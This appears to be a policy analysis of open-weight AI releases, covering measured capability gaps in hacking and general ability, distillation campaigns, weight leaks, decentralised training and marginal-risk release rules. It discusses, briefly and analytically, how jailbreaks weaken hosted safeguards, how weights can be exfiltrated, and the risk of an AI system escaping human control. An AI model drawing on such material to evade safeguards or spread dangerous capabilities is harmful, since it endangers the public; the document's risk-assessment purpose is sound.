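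The June directive is a small example of the danger. Fable 5 had classifiers that screened every request, and Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate abuse. Anthropic now also reports malicious activity to the government. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download the day after Fable went offline, has no such supervision when people run it themselves. It refused none of the practical exploit tasks that CAISI gave it. Nobody has published figures on how many of Fable's users switched to GLM-5.2.

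A government could reduce this problem by regulating hosts instead of banning them. It could let American companies serve a risky open-weight model as long as they verify their customers, keep logs and screen for the most dangerous requests. Most legitimate users would hardly notice. The rules wouldn't stop people with enough hardware to run the model themselves, but neither would a ban.

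## How long does withholding weights delay the spread of a capability?

Withholding a model's weights delays the spread of its abilities only until somebody publishes a model that can do the same things. In recent measurements, this took two to ten months, depending on the ability and the method. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed in June with the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries that nobody could keep AI's hacking abilities in friendly hands any longer.

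Many supporters of restriction accept that it only delays the spread of a capability. A delay of a few months may still be useful if defenders use it to repair software, and a few years would be much more useful. The dispute is therefore partly about how long the delay lasts. Researchers can measure something close to this, but not exactly the figure either side needs.

### The gap in hacking ability

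The most detailed public measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

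The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Each model had to complete 32 steps in sequence without human help, and had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI thinks an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all the steps.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap | Cost, open against closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 per task (Opus 4.6) |
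| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months | $1.19 against $85 per run (Opus 4.5) |

AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. GLM-5.2 kept up with the four-month-old closed models at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks, too few to show much. When AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

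The network test is weaker evidence because AISI has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long task.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also compared models at equal token use rather than equal cost. For the price of one Opus 4.5 run on the network, someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, and the extra attempts might make up for some of the difference in skill. The costs are rough because they are based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every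 time.

AISI warned that its results apply only to hacking. They also do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made an unusually large jump in April 2026. Open-weight models did not match them at first. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the newest closed models.

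But Uren's verdict in June was only a few months early. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and given it only to selected defenders. Anthropic has a stake in this finding, which supports its argument that limited release gave defenders a head start and makes a Chinese competitor look reckless. An outside estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer gap for the same model.

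A gap in months means more when models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace is steady, the gap can be converted into ability:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

With a gap of 4 to 7 months, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. At the same pace, the 2025 gap of 6 to 10 months gives a ratio of 2.4 to 4.4. But AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, was that task length doubled every 8 months, and at that pace the 2025 ratio was only 1.7 to 2.4. So it isn't clear that open-weight models have come closer in ability, even though they are fewer months behind.

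### Gaps in general ability

Epoch AI, a research group, measures general ability by combining many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

Epoch's standard for catching up is generous. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores on many resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months. Even that may be too short, because the leading companies don't release all their best models, and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers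 tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and that of the first public closed model to score at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 |
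| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

These gaps are shortest on the day an open-weight model is released and grow by one day each day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Kimi K3's weights had come out 100 days before K3.1 Pro's. If nothing better had appeared in between, the gap would have grown from 95 days to almost 195, averaging about 145. This is one reason Raschka's figures look shorter than Epoch's daily average.

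Raschka's method also gives a short gap when an open-weight model beats everything released before a jump in closed models but falls short of the jump itself. For example, it gives Llama 3.1 405B a gap of 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, more than seven months after GPT-4o came out. The seven months are more relevant to someone deciding whether to withhold a model, because they measure how long GPT-4o's ability stayed private.

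There is no clear trend in these numbers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in its October 2025 study and four in early 2026, while AISI found that the gap in hacking was shrinking. Evaluators also disagree on whether the gap is larger in hacking or in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old model in general ability and a four-month-old one in hacking, whereas Epoch's figures show open-weight models further behind in hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by an organisation that campaigns for open source, estimates a gap of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. Together, the estimates support a gap of "a few months to half a year" for 2026, but they vary too much to detect a change of a month or two.

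All of these estimates start counting when the public learns of a closed model or can use it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies take months to release a model, and Chinese companies keep improving theirs in the meantime. The gap would be longer if measured from the day a model first has an ability inside a company. The extra time doesn't help outside defenders, who can't use a model while its developer is still testing it.

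People who can't rent a rack of chips have to wait longer, until a model that good fits on their own computer. In August 2025, Epoch found that this happened within a year of a frontier model reaching the same performance.

### How soon a smaller budget is enough

The measured gaps describe large companies that were already close behind. A simple model shows how long it would take someone with much less money to reproduce an ability independently. Suppose training a model with that ability costs C today, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C ÷ gᵗ, so someone with a budget of B can afford it after:

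t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing power developers need for the same result falls about sixfold each year. The table applies that rate, and a rate half as high, to an ability that costs $100 million today.

| Budget | Years if cost falls sixfold a year | Years if cost falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
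| $50 million | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $10 million | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| $1 million | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| $100,000 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

At the faster rate, a rival with half the leader's budget is about five months behind, which is close to the gap researchers observe. A group with $1 million needs two and a half to four years. If only groups that small released weights, withholding them would delay the spread of a capability much longer than it does now.

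The model underestimates the delay in two ways. It assumes that the smaller group learns of every improvement in efficiency, but leading companies keep many of theirs secret. It also leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run. Other omissions make the estimate too long. Chips get cheaper, and if their price falls by a factor of 1.4 a year on top of the sixfold gain, the group with $1 million waits 2.2 years instead of 2.6. A group that comes second also knows that the capability is achievable and roughly how others achieved it, which saves a lot of trial and error.

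One comparison suggests that the model overestimates the delay for well-informed followers. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 11 times less computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-5. At a sixfold annual gain, Moonshot should have been about 16 months behind. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing power speculative, and Moonshot may have tuned K2.5 to the benchmarks. But if the numbers are even roughly right, Moonshot had help that the model doesn't include.

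### Distillation

American companies and officials think some of that help was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, over the 29 million or so exchanges mentioned earlier. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), these took place between 22 April and 5 June, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

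A company can train its model directly on the good answers from such exchanges, or have Claude invent tens of thousands of tasks for the model to practise on. Anthropic found that DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers, which provides the scores needed to train a model by trial and error. It found that DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

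Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. Details of the requests attributed to Moonshot matched the public profiles of its senior staff. This sounds like strong evidence that employees used Claude in breach of its terms, although the records are Anthropic's own and outsiders can't easily check them. It is much weaker evidence about how much the Chinese models depend on Claude.

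Distillation probably can't replace most of the training, because it supplies too little text. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they totalled 58 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of a pretraining run of ten trillion tokens, so Alibaba would still have needed its own large model to begin with. But the later stages of training use far less data, and they teach much of what makes a model good at programming or at working through a long task. A few billion well-chosen tokens could shorten those stages by months, though nobody outside the companies knows how many.

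The White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 is more specific and harder to believe in full. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used "a sophisticated internal platform" (CyberScoop). Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would mean the company had built a frontier model in a world-record 15 days (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia left out the three days in June when Fable was available before the American government's directive, but even 18 days is far too short to train a model of K3's size. It might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model with Fable's answers, and Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for longer, as Anthropic alleges.

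Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims, and some credited K3's technical innovations. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce also called the accusations unsupported in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It cited the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases and said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

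A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose part of its lead through distillation, because anyone who can use the model can collect its answers. Banning accounts helps only a little. Anthropic describes resellers that spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replace each account Anthropic closes. It says one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

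A developer can prevent most distillation by letting only vetted customers use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still had similar abilities about five months later. Z.ai may have relied on its own research, or distilled other closed models that were easier to access, such as GPT-5.5. Limiting access to one model has less effect when a competitor sells a comparable one.

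### Theft and leaks

Stealing the weights eliminates the delay for the thief, who gets the complete model without training anything. But a stolen model doesn't necessarily spread. A government that steals one has good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give its enemies the same ability. Someone who leaks a model out of conviction or for fun is more likely to put it online, which is how Meta lost control of LLaMA. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral also appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers. Both leaks came from people outside the company who had legitimate access, so sharing weights even with trusted partners is much riskier than letting them use a hosted model.

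The size of the weights gives defenders a small advantage. If the developer limits all traffic leaving the servers that hold them to 10 megabits per second, copying a model as large as Kimi K3 takes about 13 days instead of three hours, which gives the developer a better chance of noticing. The limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. It doesn't stop an insider who can carry out a disk, and a thief could copy the smaller models that companies now build to do the same work much faster.

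### Training spread over many small sites

Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips in one place, with very fast connections between them. Governments can detect such a site and control the sale of its chips. Decentralised training would make both much harder. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machines and only occasionally exchanges compressed summaries of the changes with the others, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough.

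The largest run of this kind known by March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. By the approximation used earlier, this took:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Training Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the American and Chinese thresholds were set. That is a little over half of Epoch's estimate for the largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, and a twelfth of its estimate for Kimi K2.5. After about 1.4 years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, a run the size of Covenant-72B's could produce a model like K2.5.

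Decentralised training currently does little to shorten the delay, because companies with ordinary data centres publish better models much sooner. It would matter if governments got those companies to stop publishing their models. The United States and China could agree to monitor large data centres, but volunteers with a few dozen machines each would be much harder to find. The volunteers' models would be years behind the frontier unless their training runs grew faster than everyone else's.

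### The gap if nobody published weights

All the gaps were measured while several strong developers were publishing their weights, so they are a reasonable guide to how much one leading company delays the spread of a capability by keeping its own weights private. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a certain score 64 days before the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's weights at once, people would have had a downloadable model of that quality about two months earlier.

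The gaps don't show how long people would wait if every developer withheld its weights, and nobody has measured that. The wait could be much longer, because published models help people build the next ones. A developer can study how somebody else's model works, use it to produce training data, or continue training it, as the national projects based on Qwen do. Without published weights, small groups would have to train from scratch, and the years in the cost table would be a better guide to the wait than the months in Raschka's.

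However, the largest Chinese companies can train models from scratch and would still have access to the answers of American models. They would probably stay fairly close to the frontier and sell access to their models instead of publishing the weights. Each additional company with such a model would increase the risk, because its weights could leak or it could later decide to publish them.

Both sides tend to overlook this difference. The gap is short partly because nobody has restricted the companies that close it, which weakens opponents' argument that the short gap makes restrictions pointless. One well-funded holdout is enough to shorten the delay from the several years supporters may hope for to months.

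Raschka's figures allow a rough guess at a case in between, in which Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights and everything else had stayed the same. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, might then have been the best in the world. It was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if so, losing the Chinese models would have added about three months to the delay. This assumes that Amazon would have built an equally good model without any Chinese weights to learn from. Ergo had also been out for only two days, and the gap would have been wider before its release.

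## How can the net effect of a release be judged?

Researchers usually judge the danger of a release by its marginal risk, the test that the NTIA applied in 2024:

marginal risk = chance of harm with the release − chance of harm without it

If another developer will publish a comparable model within months, a release may add little risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is now broad consensus that this added risk, called marginal risk, is the right measure for open models. There is much less agreement about what to compare a release with and how much added risk to accept.

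### Six steps for assessing a risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. An assessor describes who might misuse the model and how, then works out how large that risk already is without open models and what defences exist. The assessor then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and writes down the assumptions and uncertainties. The table summarises their two worked examples from February 2024.

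| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Platforms take down known images |
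| Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Many real cases; fine-tuned models are easy for non-experts to use |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the models too, and know their own systems better | Hard, since the models run on a phone, though sites can remove those made for the purpose |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

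They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. The judgment about software flaws is now out of date, because they assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By September 2026 an open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own. Because they stated their assumption, readers can see that the assessment needs to be redone.

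When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six incomplete. In biology, for example, researchers had shown that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the public internet. A researcher who only describes the threat will find this alarming, while one who also looks at the existing risk may find nothing new. This difference explains much of the early disagreement about open models. An incomplete study can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk, though its findings may still be correct.

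The existing risk is often hard to quantify. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from how often an event has happened, then adds case studies and specialists' judgement. That should work reasonably well for fraud, which happens every day, but it works much less well for engineered pandemics, which have hardly any history. The method has no real baseline for an AI system escaping human control. Its six steps also leave out risks that nobody has thought of yet.

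### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds 10% of the time using web search, 12% with a hosted closed model that refuses some requests, 14% with the best open-weight model already public, and 15% with a new open-weight model. In this invented example, three assessors could report that the new model raises the success rate by 5, 3 or 1 percentage points, depending on which alternative they compare it with.

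| Compared with | Success rate without the new model | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 5 points | Everything AI has added so far |
| A hosted closed model | 12% | 3 points | What open weights add to closed models |
| The best open-weight model already public | 14% | 1 point | What this release adds today |

The last figure is the right one for judging a developer's decision whether to publish, because it is the only one the developer can change, although the public is affected by all five points.

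The comparison with closed models also depends on how well their safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. If attackers can easily get around a hosted model's refusals, it may be nearly as useful to them as a downloaded one, and publishing the weights adds less risk.

A company can also be wrong to conclude that its model adds no risk because an equally capable one is already public. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that this conclusion holds only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining the two. So a model that runs on a laptop can add risk even if a larger one with the same abilities has been public for months, because many people can't run the larger one. A model can also cause accidents whatever other models exist. If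 it sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, every additional user is exposed to that advice.

Closed developers use these comparisons too. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, at least six of which compared the company's own risks with those of its competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. An open-weight model whose safeguards can be removed clearly lacks comparable safeguards. Publishing one could therefore lead closed developers to weaken their own protections, an effect that tests of the published model would not measure.

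*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers use baselines inconsistently. Some compare a model with the world before modern AI, roughly the technology of 2023, and others compare it with the most dangerous models already available. A reader who sees only the phrase "no significant marginal risk" can't tell which baseline the developer used.

### How small increases add up

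The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. If ten successive releases each add 0.1 points compared with the one before, all ten pass, but together they add one percentage point, five times the limit. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up.

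*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparing each open-weight release with the previous one, calling it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A relative standard can avoid this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a European railway rule that a new transport system must be at least as safe as the best existing one. That rule keeps risk from rising with each new system, whereas AI developers allow themselves a small increase each time, so the risk from their models can only stay level or rise.

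Similarly, if two companies are about to publish equivalent models, each can truthfully say that its release makes no difference, because the other will publish anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risks. To adapt its example, suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance is still 96%, so each can say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk.

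Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines. Exposure at any two of them would have caused the disease. No single company could have prevented the disease by being careful, but some legal systems hold all five liable.

One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. If the developers in the first example had to compare every model with the world before modern AI, and could add at most 0.2 points in total, the first two releases would pass and the third would fail. But once the limit had been reached, every further model would fail, including one that adds nothing to what is already public, even though blocking that model would protect nobody.

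A cumulative limit shared among all developers has the same difficulty, and somebody would also have to divide it. Allocating it first come, first served would reward whoever publishes fastest. No authority could currently enforce any other division on companies in the United States, China and Europe.

Society can also keep risk under a limit by improving its defences. If companies that make DNA to order screened their customers better, for example, the same model might add less to the chance of an attack. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that marginal risk could therefore stay low even as models improve. But developers who release models on the assumption that defences will improve are relying on other people to improve them.

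It is probably most sensible to use both baselines, for different purposes. A comparison with existing models shows whether blocking a particular release would help, and a comparison with a fixed date shows whether the total risk is still acceptable. If it isn't, all developers have to act or society has to strengthen its defences, because no single company can fix the problem by holding back its models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* makes a similar recommendation, that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

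### Weighing the benefit against the added risk

Marginal risk says nothing about benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps don't provide a way to weigh the two. The standard way is to compare expected values:

net value of a release = B − Δp × L

The release is worthwhile if Δp, the increase it causes in the probability of a disaster, is smaller than B ÷ L, where B is the benefit of the release and L is the loss if the disaster happens.

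Take a model whose publication would bring benefits worth $10 billion, and a pandemic that would cost $16 trillion. Both figures are illustrative. The break-even point is:

$10 billion ÷ $16 trillion = 1 in 1,600

The benefits are larger only if publishing the model raises the chance of such a pandemic by less than 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06 percentage points.

Nobody can measure a probability that small, and no experiment with volunteers could distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 3,000. But at 1 in 1,000 the expected loss is $16 billion and the developer should keep the weights private, while at 1 in 3,000 it is about $5 billion and the developer should publish. The calculation is still useful because it shows that believing a model is probably harmless is not enough to justify release. If there is a 90% chance that the model adds nothing to the probability and a 10% chance that it adds 1 in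 100, the average increase is 1 in 1,000, which is above the break-even point.

Benefits also need a baseline. If customers could get 80% of the $10 billion from a hosted version of the same model, publishing the weights adds only $2 billion, and the break-even point falls to 1 in 8,000. But a release may help defenders enough to make some disasters less likely, in which case Δp is negative for those disasters. A full calculation would add up Δp × L over every kind of harm.

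If someone else will soon publish a similar model, a release today has smaller benefits as well as smaller harms. If a rival will publish in four months, for example, publishing today brings four extra months of both. When benefits and harms build up evenly over time, the net effect shrinks, but a release that was harmful on balance is still harmful. The early months may even be the most harmful, because defenders haven't had time to prepare.

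Expected values also deal with part of the accumulation problem, because the formula counts every increase in risk, while a limit ignores increases that stay below it. For a loss of $16 trillion, each of the ten releases in the earlier example carries an expected loss of $16 billion, so a benefit of $10 billion wouldn't justify any of them. The formula doesn't help when several developers each expect the others to publish anyway, since each would then enter a Δp of zero.

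### What waiting is worth

Because nobody can undo a release, waiting has a value of its own, even when publishing today looks good on average.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it adds 1 in 100 to the chance of the $16 trillion pandemic, an expected loss of $160 billion. Otherwise it is harmless. The benefit is $10 billion either way. Publishing now is worth:

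0.95 × $10 billion + 0.05 × ($10 billion − $160 billion) = $2 billion

This is positive, so a developer that had to decide today should publish. But suppose a few months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. The developer would publish only a harmless model, so waiting is worth:

0.95 × $9 billion + 0.05 × $0 = $8.55 billion

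Waiting is better by more than $6 billion. With a hosted model, most of this advantage disappears because the developer can start selling access immediately and withdraw the model if the tests turn out badly.

Real tests miss some dangerous models. If the tests catch only half of them, the value of waiting falls to about $4.8 billion, which is still better than publishing now. If they catch none, it falls to $1 billion, which is worse. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as the tests catch more than about 13% of dangerous models and don't raise many false alarms. The figures are again illustrative, but in general a delay is only worthwhile if somebody learns something from it or uses the time to prepare.

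While a developer delays a release, hospitals and researchers who need to run the model on their own machines go without it, as do defenders who would have used it to find flaws in their own software. If a rival publishes a comparable model in the meantime, the developer loses customers and the delay protects nobody after that date. With capability gaps of a few months, a single company can't delay access to a capability for much longer than that, though this may be enough time for tests that take weeks.

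Governments face a related choice, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. People on both sides therefore recommend waiting, some before releasing models and others before restricting them. These kinds of waiting differ because a legislature can repeal a bad restriction, though it may be slow to do so, but can't undo downloads of a model that has already been released.

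### Why experts who agree on the facts still disagree

Two experts may agree that a release would add 1 in 2,000 to the chance of the $16 trillion pandemic, yet disagree about whether to publish. The expected loss is $8 billion and the benefit is $10 billion. One expert weighs gains and losses equally and would publish. The other thinks society should pay extra to avoid catastrophes it might not recover from, and so counts the loss double, as $16 billion, and would keep the weights private. More evidence about the model would not resolve their disagreement over how to weigh losses. Bengio and colleagues note that even the case for publishing relatively harmless models depends on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept.

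People also disagree about which side should have to prove its case. There is rarely good evidence that a new model would cause a disaster, or that it wouldn't, so whichever side has to provide the evidence usually loses. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the signatories of the July 2026 letter is about this.

People also disagree about fairness. Someone who cares most about poorer countries may value cheap access far above its market price. But a pandemic would also harm people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. The formula adds up dollars regardless of who gains and who loses, so a person can accept its numbers and still reject its answer as unfair.

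### From a calculation to a release rule

Before a release, developers usually test a model for particular dangerous abilities rather than calculate the release's expected value. They decide in advance what to do if the model has those abilities. For example, a developer might limit a model to verified customers if it crosses one threshold and withhold it if it crosses a higher one.

The thresholds should be lower for open weights because a hosted model has working safeguards around it. If these stop a share s of serious misuse, then:

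risk added by the hosted model = (1 − s) × risk added by the open-weight model

If a hosted model's safeguards stop 90% of misuse, the underlying model could be ten times as dangerous as an open-weight one without adding more risk. If they stop only half, it could be at most twice as dangerous. How much stricter the rules for open weights should be therefore depends largely on how well closed developers protect their models. The many jailbreaks that researchers have found suggest these developers shouldn't be too confident in their safeguards.

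Tse and colleagues set out such a rule in their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI. They assess a release along four dimensions:

- The deployment environment is where people will run the model and who, if anyone, will oversee them.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and computing power as the developer.
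- The enabling capability is what the model could do after the most capable of these attackers had modified it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society could withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement instead of setting a separate test for each. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer no longer controls who uses it or how.

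By this reasoning, whether a model is acceptable could depend on how well prepared a country is. But a developer can't publish weights only in well-prepared countries. For a harm that crosses borders, such as a pandemic, the developer would have to judge the release by the resilience of the least prepared country, so the rule is stricter than it first appears.

Tse and colleagues recommend that a developer test its own model by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, as an attacker would, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the results with existing open and closed models. The developer should test again whenever it significantly changes the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use. The results place the model in one of three zones. If the model is green, the developer can release the weights, provided that even modified versions would be acceptably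 safe. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, such as hosted access while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. If the model is red, the developer suspends the release.

Z.AI's support counts in the framework's favour, because the company is a leading publisher of open weights and the framework sets stricter thresholds for open models and calls for stopping some releases altogether. But developers place their own models in the framework's zones by overall judgement, without numerical limits, so an outsider would struggle to show that a developer had chosen the wrong zone. This weakness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

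Tse and colleagues present Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of their approach. Their framework appeared three months after that release, so Z.AI was in effect endorsing a decision it had already made. The two-week delay gave Z.AI time to look for serious faults, but afterwards anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

Staged release is a practical way to get the value of waiting. The developer can reverse every stage before the last, and can learn from each group of users before admitting the next. It works best if the early stages use hosted access, so that partners have no weights to leak. Vetted partners behave differently from criminals, however, so a trial without misuse provides only limited reassurance. If the developer has already decided to publish regardless of the results, staging only delays the release. A developer could make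 the process more credible by stating beforehand which results would make it stop.

Toh and Jain would give the final decision on release to an independent body instead of the developer. The body would assign each system to one of three tiers based on its ability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and demonstrated safety. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. Educational models would have open weights, models for research and development would have open or restricted weights, and frontier models would never be available for public download. This scheme is much easier to check than an overall judgement, but it would rule out publishing a frontier model even if tests found nothing wrong with it.

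### What the tests can't tell

Any rule of this kind depends on the quality of the tests behind it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Similarly, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, its newest public model in February 2026, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

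Zhang traces part of the problem to developers who don't say which attackers they mean. A model that doesn't help a trained virologist may help a chemistry student a lot, so "no significant uplift" means little unless the developer describes the attacker. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before they run the tests. It would then be harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

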